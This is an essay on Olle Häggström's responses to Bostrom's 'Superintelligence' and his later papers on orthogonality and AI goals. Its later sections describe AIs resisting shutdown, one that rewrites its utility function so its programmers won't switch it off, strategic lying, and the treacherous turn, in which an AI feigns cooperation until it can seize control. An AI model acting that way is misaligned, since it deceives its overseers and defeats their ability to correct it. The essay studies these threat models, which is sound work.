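# Olle Häggström on Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence" and Bostrom's later ideas

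## What did Häggström say about "Superintelligence" in 2014?

Olle Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, where he took his doctorate in 1994. Most of his research is in probability theory. According to his Chalmers profile, *Olle Häggström*, he has shifted much of his attention in recent years to futurology, AI safety and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. In July 2014 he published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a book about how people might build a superintelligence and whether they would survive it. In Bostrom's usage, a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all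 domains of interest. Häggström was one of the book's first and warmest reviewers.

Häggström had written about the subject before. In an index of his blog posts on the book and its themes, Häggström (2014) listed a dozen earlier items, starting on March 31, 2013 with a piece on the economics of "the Singularity". A week later he wrote about Bostrom and the importance of avoiding human extinction. The Singularity is a popular name for what Bostrom calls an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because each AI is better than its makers at building the next one. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the physicist Max Tegmark, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. When Häggström introduced a guest post by his colleague David Sumpter (2013), *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, he reported that one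 of the complaints he heard most often was that he gave "crazy futurist scenarios" far too much credibility. He allowed that the critics might be right, and he replied to Sumpter's post the next day.

### The review in Axess

Häggström reviewed *Superintelligence* in issue 6/2014 of the Swedish magazine Axess. The editors headlined the review *En ren kontrollfråga* (2014), "Purely a matter of control", with a pun on *ren* that Häggström thought pointless. On September 10 he posted his own English translation on his blog as *Superintelligence review* (2014).

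Häggström begins with the theme section on robots and jobs that Axess had run earlier that year. He writes that unemployment is a smaller worry than the longer-term question of whether anyone can control the machines. He cites a warning to that effect by Stephen Hawking and three coauthors, as well as Alan Turing's 1951 essay, which predicted that machines would overtake humans and then take control. He grants that AI researchers have a somewhat embarrassing record of predictions and that no machine in 2014 had general intelligence anywhere near the human level, but he points to narrower successes by then in chess, the quiz game Jeopardy and driverless cars.

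The rest depends on the next argument, that once an AI exceeds human general intelligence, it is also better than humans at building AI. It can then build a better AI, which can build a better one still. Häggström says, without elaborating, that variations of this feedback are likely to lead very quickly to superintelligence.

Häggström had been much more careful a year earlier. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, Häggström (2013) reviewed a long exchange between the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks it reasonably likely if civilization does not collapse first. He was "somewhat more convinced" by Yudkowsky, but on who was right he wrote "I don't know". He struggled with Hanson's objection that a good word processor also speeds up research, including research on word processors, yet word processors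 never set off an explosion. Häggström tried to answer it with rough numbers. Writing takes up perhaps 2 percent of research and development, so a better word processor can save at most 2 percent, and the gain soon runs out. The thinking inside an AI might make up 90 percent. But even if the AI became infinitely fast at that share, the remaining tenth would take as long as before, so research as a whole would go at most ten times faster. The explosion would continue only if the AI also found ways to speed up the remaining tenth, and Häggström could not see why a word processor could not help do the same. He was not sure that Yudkowsky had answered this objection, and he did not mention it in Axess.

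Drawing on Bostrom, Häggström then says that a superintelligence might solve all our problems or wipe us out, and that we have to prepare before it arrives because afterwards may be too late. It could be dangerous even if it had no military purpose. He illustrates this with Bostrom's machine for making paperclips. If such a machine becomes the seed of an intelligence explosion and its builders have not planned with extreme caution, it may turn the entire solar system, including people, into paperclips.

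On dates, Häggström writes that it is hard to say whether 2030 or 2200 is the more realistic prediction. (His own expectations have since moved closer. In *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, a talk given in Lund, Häggström (2025) called the handling of AI the largest and most acute of the questions on which humanity's fate depends.) He admires the same restraint in Bostrom, who qualifies nearly every prediction and recommendation. In the preface Bostrom describes his own book as "likely to be seriously wrong and misleading", but adds that the alternatives are substantially worse, including the "null hypothesis" that we can safely ignore superintelligence for now. This attitude is attractive, but it also makes the book hard to criticize, because Bostrom has already conceded that it probably contains errors, and a critic who finds one still has to show that ignoring the subject would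 be safer.

### The two theses and the control problem

Two claims give reason to take the paperclip machine seriously. Häggström calls the pair a cornerstone of the book, and Bostrom had published both two years earlier.

The first is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He defines intelligence as only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so an agent that spends eternity counting grains of sand may be strange but need not be stupid. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also points out that the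 thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easily programmers could give a superintelligence the goal they had in mind.

The second is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. Less obviously, even an agent with a modest goal can have a use for more resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less than the one before, but as long as checking has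 no downside for the agent and it has no better option, it keeps checking.

Häggström explains all this in a paragraph, in terms of "ultimate drives" and "instrumental drives". A reader pointed out in a Swedish comment that Bostrom prefers "goals" or "values" and gives his reasons in a note to chapter 7. The difference matters. "Drive" is the term of Stephen Omohundro, the AI researcher who first developed the idea of convergent means, and in the 2012 paper Bostrom objects that it suggests a psychological tug that willpower might sometimes resist. He remarks that people have no drive to file their tax returns, but file them because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. An AI that resists shutdown would likewise do so as a step in a plan, so nobody should count on willpower to stop it.

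The two theses lead Häggström to what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to make an intelligence explosion turn out well for humanity. In Häggström's account of Bostrom, the task is to turn the explosion into a "controlled detonation". The makers have to give the AI the right goals before it becomes superintelligent, because after that it will not let them tamper with it. The smallest mistake may bring complete disaster. Häggström gives the example of an AI whose ultimate aim is to do things that make us happy. It may decide to rewire our brains so that we are happy all the time, whatever happens to us. Such an AI would be working as designed, but its makers would have given it the wrong goal.

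Häggström suspects that some readers will find the many difficulties overwhelming and declare the situation hopeless. Bostrom does not, but he cannot do the work alone, and only a tiny fraction of the many thousands of AI researchers in 2014 took a serious interest in the control problem. Häggström, a mathematician, quotes Bostrom's call for recruits to "a research challenge worthy of some of the next generation's best mathematical talent".

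He ends by recommending the book over James Miller's *Singularity Rising* and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* to anyone who will read only one of the three, though he admits that Barrat's is easier to read. If *Superintelligence* gets the reception it deserves, he writes, it may turn out to be the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, "or ever". Carson's 1962 book was about the damage that pesticides do. His comparison was roughly right about attention. The Financial Times later reported that *Superintelligence* had reached the New York Times bestseller list and that Bill Gates had strongly recommended it, while some AI experts accused Bostrom of alarmism. But *Silent Spring* owes its standing largely to the pesticide controls that followed it, and attention alone doesn't show that *Superintelligence* had a comparable effect.

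### The doubts in the footnote

Häggström raises almost no objections of his own in the review. The doubts are in a footnote to the blog version, where he names two responses to the book as among the most interesting he had seen.

One is a blog post by Hanson, who still did not believe in what Bostrom calls a fast takeoff, a rise from human level to superintelligence within days or less. Hanson thinks of intelligence as a large collection of separate mental skills, with no single place at which to improve it. To overtake the whole world, a project would have to improve hundreds or thousands of these skills at once, and faster than everyone else combined. Häggström calls the argument "clearly worthy of serious attention". If Hanson is right, Häggström's review loses much of its urgency, because its warning that we must get everything right beforehand depends on there being little time to correct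 mistakes afterwards.

Häggström cites Tegmark for reasons to think the control problem is even harder than Bostrom suggests. The review states flatly that an AI will want to preserve its ultimate drive, but Tegmark doubts this. People often change their goals as they learn more, and he sees no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. If we programmed an AI to maximize the number of humans whose souls go to heaven, it might start by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then arrive at a complete science of the human mind and discover that there are no souls. It is unclear what the AI would do then. Tegmark fears that any goal we state in today's concepts, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, could become undefined in the same way. He is confident only that goals stated in terms of physics, such as arrangements of particles or amounts of energy, would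 stay well defined, and we have no reason to think that pursuing any of those would keep humans alive.

Bostrom had already given part of a reply in the 2012 paper, where he suggests that when people's values seem to drift, they may often just be discovering what they already valued. In a footnote, he adds that an agent whose picture of the world changes might translate its old goal into the new picture. That would work for many goals, but not for the one about souls, because the new picture contains nothing to translate them into. Häggström returned to Tegmark's challenge in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019).

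### Two other early reviewers

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was much less impressed by the book. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) called the opening chapters on the possible routes to superintelligence the best survey he had seen, but found serious flaws in most of the rest. He objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, and assumes that power grows along with it. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and us to the gap between us and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

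Davis's main complaint is about ethics. He quotes the line about mathematical talent that Häggström liked and disagrees with it, arguing that teaching a machine ethics as people now understand it is "one of the easier problems facing AI". He reasons that an AI that can manipulate people, as Bostrom's can, must already have a good grasp of what people consider moral, and he finds it hard to see why getting it to follow that morality would be technically difficult. He suggests choosing a set of admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI cannot influence their opinions, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. For safety, he would add an off switch that the machine cannot reach.

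The rule is cleverer than it looks, because it uses the AI's own understanding of people, so the programmers don't have to define goodness. It would probably rule out the forced rewiring of brains. But under the orthogonality thesis, which Davis does not discuss, we can't assume that an AI that understands a morality will follow it. Timing is also a problem, because Davis concedes that his rule is useless until an AI has very powerful understanding, whereas Häggström, following Bostrom, says that the goals must be in place before the AI is strong enough to refuse them. Whether there is comfortably enough time between those two points depends largely on how fast the takeoff is, so Hanson's doubts are relevant here too. Although Davis is the skeptic, he says he would not object to rules halting AI research far short of human intelligence, a suggestion that does not appear in Häggström's review.

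Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, came much closer to Häggström's verdict. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, called the book "by far the best work on these issues to date" and thought that Bostrom had demolished the null hypothesis. He had the advantage of writing later, when Elon Musk had already given $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, $1.5 million of it for a center under Bostrom. But Brundage put the doubts into the body of his review. Bostrom models the growth of intelligence as a ratio:

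rate of growth = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power, the top of the fraction, is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance, the bottom, is how hard the system is to improve. The explosion happens because optimization power can grow very fast once the AI itself supplies most of the effort. Brundage cites the researcher Katja Grace, who used funding as a stand-in for effort and found surprisingly little evidence that it was strongly linked to the pace of progress. He also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that recalcitrance might grow as well, so that machines hit a wall of complexity. Brundage thought the book "hardly settles the issue", though he did not think these objections refuted Bostrom. He was also disappointed by how little concrete policy it offers. Bostrom wants society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed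 up protective ones, but says little about which ones or how.

Häggström had less room than Brundage and wrote for a more general readership. He told his blog readers that he wanted to discuss far more issues than he could fit into the review, and between September 12 and 18 he published five more posts on the book. In the first, he asked whether human values might be fundamentally incoherent.

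## Which of Bostrom's ideas about an AI's values did he dispute?

The dispute arose from Bostrom's discussion of what a superintelligence should want. Bostrom thinks the obvious way to give it goals, writing them down, is very hard because of what he calls perverse instantiation. This happens when the AI does exactly what its makers asked, but in a way they did not foresee and would hate. Häggström (2014) repeats one of Bostrom's examples in *Superintelligence odds and ends I*. If we tell the AI to make us smile, it may paralyze our facial muscles so that we smile whatever our mood.

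A superintelligence would surely know that we meant something else. But *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to the chapter for a reading group on the internet forum LessWrong, explains that the AI's goal is to make people smile, not to do what the programmers had in mind. One member of the group thought a safe order was easy to phrase: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. This member argued that an AI that cannot understand "disturbing the world" could hardly understand "make ten paperclips" either. But programmers don't write goals in English, as the member granted, and a paperclip is much easier to define in code than an undisturbed world.

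Bostrom therefore looks mainly at indirect methods, in which the makers tell the AI how to find out what to value. Of these, he seems most inclined to endorse coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under CEV, an AI pursues what humanity would want if we knew more and thought better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, adds that the AI acts only to the extent that most people, improved in this way, would want the same things. Nearly all of them might agree, for example, that they don't want to become paperclips. The improvement matters because, as Häggström puts it, we disagree with each other, our values are confused, and many of us are "jerks or jackasses".

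LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: nobody knows how to program it, and people's values may not converge. Häggström's worry is related to the second problem, but it would arise even if everyone agreed.

### Striving and bliss

Häggström begins with a future that nearly everyone would reject. All humans lie in beds, attached to life-support machines and unable to communicate, while electrodes in their brains give them the most pleasurable experiences a human brain can have. The philosopher Robert Nozick had used a similar case to argue that people want more from life than pleasant experiences. Häggström thinks we reject this future because the people in it have nothing left to strive for, so their lives have no meaning.

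Suppose, then, that we choose a future F1 in which people do have something to strive for. Something must be missing from their lives. Let F2 be just like F1, except that people now have the missing thing. F2 is better "almost by definition", since otherwise the thing would not have been worth striving for. If F2 still leaves something worth striving for, the same reasoning gives an even better F3, and so on. Häggström asks what follows if these improvements soon lead to the beds and the electrodes. Our preferences would then run in a circle:

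F1 < F2 < F3 < ... < permanent bliss < F1

Here "<" means "is worse than". For every future in the circle, there is another we prefer, so even a superintelligence could not offer one that fits our values. CEV can handle some disagreement between people, because the AI acts only where their improved wishes agree, but this doesn't solve the problem of a circle that everyone shares. Häggström says we could always make our values coherent by changing them, but perhaps only by giving up some of the most central ones.

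A reader commented in Swedish under the post that what is good for us may be a whole sequence: thinking through our goals, finding some of them rewarding, trying to reach them, meeting and overcoming unexpected difficulties, succeeding, and reflecting on how we have grown. This is a good reply because it undermines the step from F1 to F2. The two futures can't differ only in the missing thing, since people who have it can no longer pursue it. If the pursuit was worth something, F2 may be the worse of the two. A climber who badly wants to reach a summit may still turn down a helicopter. The end of the argument is also weak, because even if every step were an improvement, the steps might never lead to the beds. People who get what they want usually find something else to want.

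The reader pointed out a problem with this reply, which is that the more complicated our theory of a good life is, the harder it is to get an AI to put it into practice without perverse instantiation. A superintelligence that could give us almost anything would also have to refrain from helping at times, or we would have nothing left to do.

Häggström suggested only that the argument might reveal a fundamental contradiction in our values. He did not know how serious it was and thought there might be some gentle way around it. But our values might contain another contradiction that can't be avoided, which would spoil any long-term plan for humanity meant to fit them, with or without a superintelligence. In a footnote, he applied the argument to God. Perhaps even a good God can't satisfy us, because a world of electrodes would be meaningless and in any other world we would complain about every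 dip in our well-being. He then mostly retracted this, because God could have limited our suffering to something like dust specks in the eye but instead allowed the Holocaust. The LessWrong reading group also discussed the objection.

### The Milky Way preserve

The next day, in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), Häggström turned to another indirect method, which Bostrom calls moral rightness. The makers tell the AI to work out what is objectively right and adopt that as its goal. Häggström is inclined to think that there is no objective morality, and suggests telling the AI to shut itself down if it finds this out. Bostrom is more concerned that there might be one and that it might be bad for us. One candidate is hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is whichever gives the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. If that is the true morality, the AI would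 convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so we would probably all die. Häggström adds a bleaker possibility in a footnote. If every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, and evolution has led us to believe otherwise, the best achievable balance is zero, and the AI would exterminate everyone to reach it.

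Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI would turn everything into hedonium except a small preserve, "say the Milky Way", where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. He would be inclined to prefer this option. He concedes that preferring it means not putting morality first unconditionally, but he considers it consistent with "placing great weight on morality".

Bostrom considers the sacrifice of morality tiny. There are about a hundred billion other galaxies, so the project of maximizing pleasure would keep 99.999999999 percent of its material if the Milky Way became a preserve. Häggström imagines Bostrom doing the final bit of programming and choosing between the two worlds. They differ only in the Milky Way, so he argues that what happens elsewhere should have no bearing on the choice. As an illustration, he suggests that Bostrom may be choosing 10^24 beings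 who thrive for trillions of years over 10^45 beings who would be even happier for about as long. With these numbers, Bostrom would give up 10^21 happier beings for each one in the preserve. Häggström asks whether this wouldn't dwarf every other immoral act ever committed on our planet.

Bostrom's defense is that the good achieved is nearly as great "in fractional terms". Häggström replies that this may be as misguided as justifying a murder on the grounds that more than 7 billion other people are still alive and well. In fractional terms the murder is the larger loss, since one person in 7 billion is about 14 times the share that one galaxy in a hundred billion is.

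Häggström is right against a strict hedonistic utilitarian, who adds up pleasure and so counts the same loss in the Milky Way whatever the other galaxies contain. But Bostrom was describing how much weight someone gives to morality relative to other things they care about, and the share given to morality does matter for that. A billionaire who gives away 99 percent of a fortune places great weight on charity, even if the remaining 1 percent could have saved many lives. The murder analogy also gets some of its force from ordinary morality, in which it matters that the victim exists. The preserve kills nobody, though it means that the 10^45 happier beings never come into existence. Without the preserve, everyone now alive probably dies. Most people give weight to this difference, although hedonistic utilitarianism does not.

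Häggström shares Bostrom's intuitive preference for the preserve. He does not know what he would do "under these extreme circumstances", and he admits that he too might be seduced by the fractional argument he has just condemned. He disputes only Bostrom's claim that someone who chooses the preserve still gives morality great weight.

*Superintelligence 24* (KatjaGrace, 2015) opened this part of the book for discussion in the LessWrong group in February 2015. A member called diegocaleiro was "mildly shocked" by Häggström's objection, and thought it seemed inhuman to deny us one galaxy if we had managed to build a safe AI and fill over 99.9 percent of the universe with good. diegocaleiro also argued that in an infinite universe a finite amount of extra pleasure might make no moral difference. Another member replied that by this logic no finite action would ever matter, and diegocaleiro accepted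 that this follows if the universe is infinite and morality is a matter of adding things up. That implication is unacceptable, because it would also excuse anything anyone does on Earth. A third member liked the idea of giving different moralities different galaxies but doubted that all of them could share a universe. A galaxy devoted to noble struggle might contain more suffering than happiness, and people who care above all about reducing suffering would object to it wherever it was. This would be a problem for the preserve if people in it need something to strive for.

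### Is orthogonality true?

In a footnote to the same post, Häggström also raises the possibility that a superintelligence might discover objective morality and act on it without being told to, which he says Bostrom does not consider. He guesses that this is probably false, but he doesn't find it implausible enough to rule out. If it were true, it would contradict the orthogonality thesis and Bostrom's principle that a sufficiently advanced AI will preserve its final goal. Häggström finds both ideas plausible, but nobody has proved them, and either "might simply be false". After his separate 2019 critique of the framework, he challenged orthogonality directly in a joint paper.

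He wrote *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is a numerical statement of everything an agent cares about. The paper distinguishes two versions of the thesis:

- Strong: in every environment, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.
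- Weak: for almost any level of intelligence and almost any final goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible.

Miller and colleagues reject only the strong version. An AI normally has good reason to keep its goal, because it judges any proposed change by the goal it has now. A paperclip maximizer that considers switching to thumbtacks will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and will usually keep its goal. But an AI can have reason to change its goal when other agents can see at least part of its utility function and treat it differently as a result. In one of their examples, a paperclip maximizer of roughly human intelligence expects that its programmers might turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once they were no longer a threat. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips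 and to the programmers' wishes. The new goal is real, but the AI adopted it because it expected the change to lead to more paperclips.

The same reasoning can produce much less pleasant goals. An AI might give itself a real desire for revenge, so that its threats are believable, or a horror of giving in to blackmail, so that nobody tries it. It might not even want to be honest. Suppose it defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI knows which. An attacker will leave the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroy it if he knows it is weak, and raid only the surrounding fields if he is unsure. An AI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals a weak castle, and it loses the castle half the time. If the AI is a known liar, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and always raids the fields, which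 may be better for the AI on average.

A reader commenting on Häggström's announcement of the paper, *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (2020), suggested that the honest AI could use a public random number generator to stay silent with probability p even when its castle is strong. When the AI is silent, the probability that its castle is weak is then 1/(1 + p), or two-thirds if p = 1/2. If that leaves the attacker unsure enough to raid only the fields, the AI never loses its castle, and a quarter of the time the attacker leaves it alone altogether. The honest AI then does better than the liar. If one extra move can reverse the result in such a simple game, we can't expect to predict which goals a superintelligence would adopt in a complicated one. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about negotiations.

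They take their argument furthest by imagining a universe full of equally advanced AIs that compete for scarce resources, where falling slightly behind means death. Each AI gains a little by giving up some of its original goal in favor of whatever makes others treat it well, and unless the AIs agree on a limit, competition pushes them to give up nearly all of it. They might end up with almost the same utility function, though the authors stress that this is only a possibility. In the game of chicken, for instance, aggressive and passive players can coexist.

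It is debatable whether any of this contradicts orthogonality. Miller and colleagues admit that they could have presented most of their examples as exceptions to goal preservation instead. They chose orthogonality because a smarter AI understands game theory better, so the goal it ends up with depends on how intelligent it is. They also became more careful in stating the claim. The title and abstract of the January 2020 preprint, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, do not include the word "strong". By December they had added it and ended the abstract with a new sentence: "Nothing in our analysis weakens arguments concerning the risks of AGI."

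### The reply to Müller and Cannon

The following year, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon attacked those arguments in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reduce the standard case to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and humans could not control it, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving given goals. If the meanings differ, the conclusion does not follow. If both premises are instead about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because humans can reflect on and revise their goals, and a superintelligence should be able to as well.

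Müller and Cannon think that insisting on instrumental intelligence doesn't work either. A chess program that thinks only about chess is no threat to humanity. To become one, it would have to think beyond the game and realize, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why an AI that can realize this wouldn't also ask whether winning is worth it. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but can't think that keeping promises is better than breaking them. This limit seems arbitrary to them. They still think that badly designed AI could do great damage, and add that they may be wrong and that the risk deserves investigation.

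Häggström had commented on a draft of their paper, and in September 2021 he replied with *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, in which he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about whether killing all humans is bad. But he argues that it would conclude that the killing is bad only if this were true, because greater intelligence also makes an agent better at rejecting falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For an AI whose only goal is to win at Go, "bad" means fewer wins, so killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero if it doesn't change the number of wins. Humans revise their goals more readily, but Häggström suggests that this may be because we are confused about what we want.

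Such an AI could still change its goal under pressure. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that kidnaps a paperclip maximizer and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The maximizer obeys because that leaves more paperclips. It has then reflected on its final goal and given it up through purely instrumental reasoning.

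Häggström next examines the assumption behind all this, that "bad" has no meaning independent of the AI's goals. For morality alone to stop the AI, there must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and anyone who knows them must be moved to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is skeptical of it but cannot rule it out, and he admits that if it is true, most of his reasoning fails. He also concedes that one of his arguments is somewhat circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that another goal was better, he answered that an AI that switched for this reason would never have been a true paperclip maximizer. That answer presupposes that an AI can have such a stable final goal, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher Leonard Dung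 later argued, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, that people who expect moral knowledge to make a superintelligence good misunderstand what follows from the link between moral knowledge and motivation.

The Tall Order would not necessarily save us. If it is true and hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, the AI would turn us into hedonium because that would be the right thing to do. Müller and Cannon had written that nobody who warns of AI risk holds that human extinction might be ethically best, though sad for us as humans. Häggström answers that Bostrom comes very close to that position in his passage on the Milky Way preserve. Here he cites the passage in Bostrom's defense, although he had used it against him in 2014.

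Häggström concludes that the Tall Order has some probability between zero and one, so it lowers the risk without removing it. This conclusion is safe but weak, because it would hold even if the risk were one in a trillion. He knows this, and says in a footnote that his own estimate of the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is broadly similar to the philosopher Toby Ord's 10 percent. He gives his reasons for that figure in his Swedish book *Tänkande maskiner* (2021), and his reply to Müller and Cannon adds little to them.

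The reply is compatible with the joint paper, which it cites for further cases like the kidnapping. In both papers, the AI gives up its goal only when the change serves its old goal, and nothing makes the new goal more moral. The case for AI risk does not need strong orthogonality, but it needs somewhat more than the weak version, which says only that some environment exists in which a superintelligence can keep a dangerous goal. Our world has to be such an environment, and it would be if one AI rose so fast that it could ignore everyone else. Miller and colleagues say that an AI in that position would probably leave its goal alone. The two papers differ in emphasis. In 2020 Häggström and his coauthors believed there was a "vast number of situations" in which an AI would gain by changing its goal. A year later he wrote that such changes would happen "rarely or never" outside special game-theoretic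 cases. How special those cases are depends on how many rivals the AI has to deal with, and a slow takeoff would probably leave it with more.

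## How has he used the control problem and the treacherous turn?

When Häggström reviewed *Superintelligence*, his own research was partly aimed at the kind of breakthrough Bostrom warns about. He and Claes Strannegård had taken part in a couple of projects whose ultimate goal was an artificial general intelligence. On September 15, 2014, in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, he asked whether he was knowingly worsening humanity's chances of survival to do work he enjoyed or to promote his career. Bostrom finds no simple answer to whether faster or slower progress would be safer. Häggström tended to think slower was usually better, so he owed his readers a defense of his research.

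### The ratio argument

His defense was that the speed of AI research matters less than the ratio between that speed and the speed of progress on the control problem, the problem of making an intelligence explosion turn out well. Suppose that AI research has a distance A left to cover before an intelligence explosion and moves at speed a, while control research has a distance C left and moves at speed c. Control research finishes first if C/c is less than A/a, or in other words if

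a / c < A / C

If the two distances are fixed, doubling both speeds brings the explosion closer but doesn't change which side finishes first. Häggström admitted that his two papers with Strannegård showed "no hint" of work on control. He hoped instead to raise the very low proportion of AI researchers who cared about control, by being one himself and by influencing others. He cited the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who guessed that the harm from slightly speeding up a technology is small compared with the benefit of having the right people in a position to influence it.

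The small size of the field at the time supported his argument. The next day, in *Superintelligence odds and ends IV* (2014), he estimated that barely ten people, if that, were working seriously on the control problem. If there were twelve, one recruit would increase their number by about 8 percent, while one more person among ten thousand AI researchers would add 0.01 percent. But the recruit has to end up working on control, and anyone who enjoys building AI can tell themselves that they will have a good influence on their colleagues. Häggström granted that he might be deluding himself.

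He later became much more skeptical of companies that combine the two kinds of work. In *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* (Fri Tanke, 2023), an afterword to a later edition of *Tänkande maskiner*, he notes that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to AI alignment. Alignment is the work of making sure that the first truly powerful AI systems have goals in line with human values. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all stressed their interest in alignment, but Häggström did not think this made any of them immune to the pressure to neglect safety to build such systems first.

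### Drexler's argument and honest speech

Häggström found a second possible defense in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom borrows it from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. It applies to any dangerous technology X:

1. X carries great risks.
2. Reducing them will take a period of serious preparation.
3. The preparation will start only when large parts of society take X seriously.
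4. They will take it seriously only when a big effort to develop X is already under way.
5. An effort that starts earlier will take longer, because it has less existing technology to build on.
6. An earlier start therefore leaves more time for preparation and reduces the risks more.
7. A serious effort to develop X should therefore begin immediately.

Suppose that developing X would take 30 years if work started in 2014, but only 15 years if it started in 2030, when computers are better. X would arrive in 2044 with the early start and in 2045 with the late one. The early start would bring X only one year sooner and give society twice as long to prepare, so the danger of X becomes a reason to hurry.

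However, even if society won't prepare until a large effort has begun, it doesn't follow that it will prepare then. Häggström's later writings suggest that the large effort has made people notice AI but has led to little of the expected preparation. The 2023 afterword describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, AI went from a subject mainly for experts to one that people discussed heatedly in schools and workplaces. But in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), he complains that the risk of an AI catastrophe has still received very little attention from mainstream media, the public and policymakers.

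In 2014 Häggström didn't dispute any of the seven steps, but he was uneasy about the kind of thinking behind them, in which people choose what to say or do by guessing how others will react. Bostrom introduces the argument in a passage on politics, where he warns that any message will be misunderstood and distorted and will "bounce around like a pinball". People may then be tempted to send the message most likely to get the desired response, even if another would be more accurate. Häggström wrote that he often deliberately says things that are not strategically optimal. If everyone said only what was strategically best, nobody could see what anyone else really thought, which he called "a nightmare scenario". Bostrom has similar qualms, saying that trying to outwit one another gains nothing overall, wastes time and makes people harder to trust when they do give their own opinions.

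One reader answered that we surely live in that nightmare already. Another thought that speakers should always adjust the message to the listener, and pointed out that the world was doing little about climate change even though the dangers were known. Candor isn't enough to get people to act. But the strategist has to predict how people will react to a message, and if messages bounce around like Bostrom's pinball, the prediction will often be wrong and the strategist will have given up some honesty for nothing.

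Most of the post of September 16 is also about candor. Häggström had found a footnote where Bostrom says that people seriously interested in the control problem seem to come disproportionately from "one extreme end of the intelligence distribution". Bostrom and Yudkowsky were the two best-known members of this tiny group, so Bostrom was breaking the rule against talking about one's own intelligence. Häggström liked the honesty, though he knew it could antagonize people. He also enjoyed the end of the footnote, where Bostrom predicts that mediocrities and cranks will flood the field if it becomes fashionable, because a main purpose of the book was to make the field better known. The last of the five posts, *What is an important research accomplishment?*, followed on September 18, according to Häggström's index.

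### Why good behavior is weak evidence

The idea in the book that frightened Häggström most is in chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?". The philosopher John Danaher, who went through the book on his blog, *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2014), thought this chapter was the most important. He expected critics to attack its reasoning, but thought that if Bostrom was right, there was "something truly disturbing" about creating superintelligent AI.

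Bostrom imagines that people judge AI by its record. Early systems cause accidents because they are stupid, and the accidents become rarer as the systems get smarter, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. This is true up to a point. While an AI is weak, it cooperates, and does so better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it strikes without warning and begins to remake the world according to its own goals. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. An AI with goals its makers would object to can do this without malfunctioning or changing its mind, because cooperating is its best plan only while they can still shut it down.

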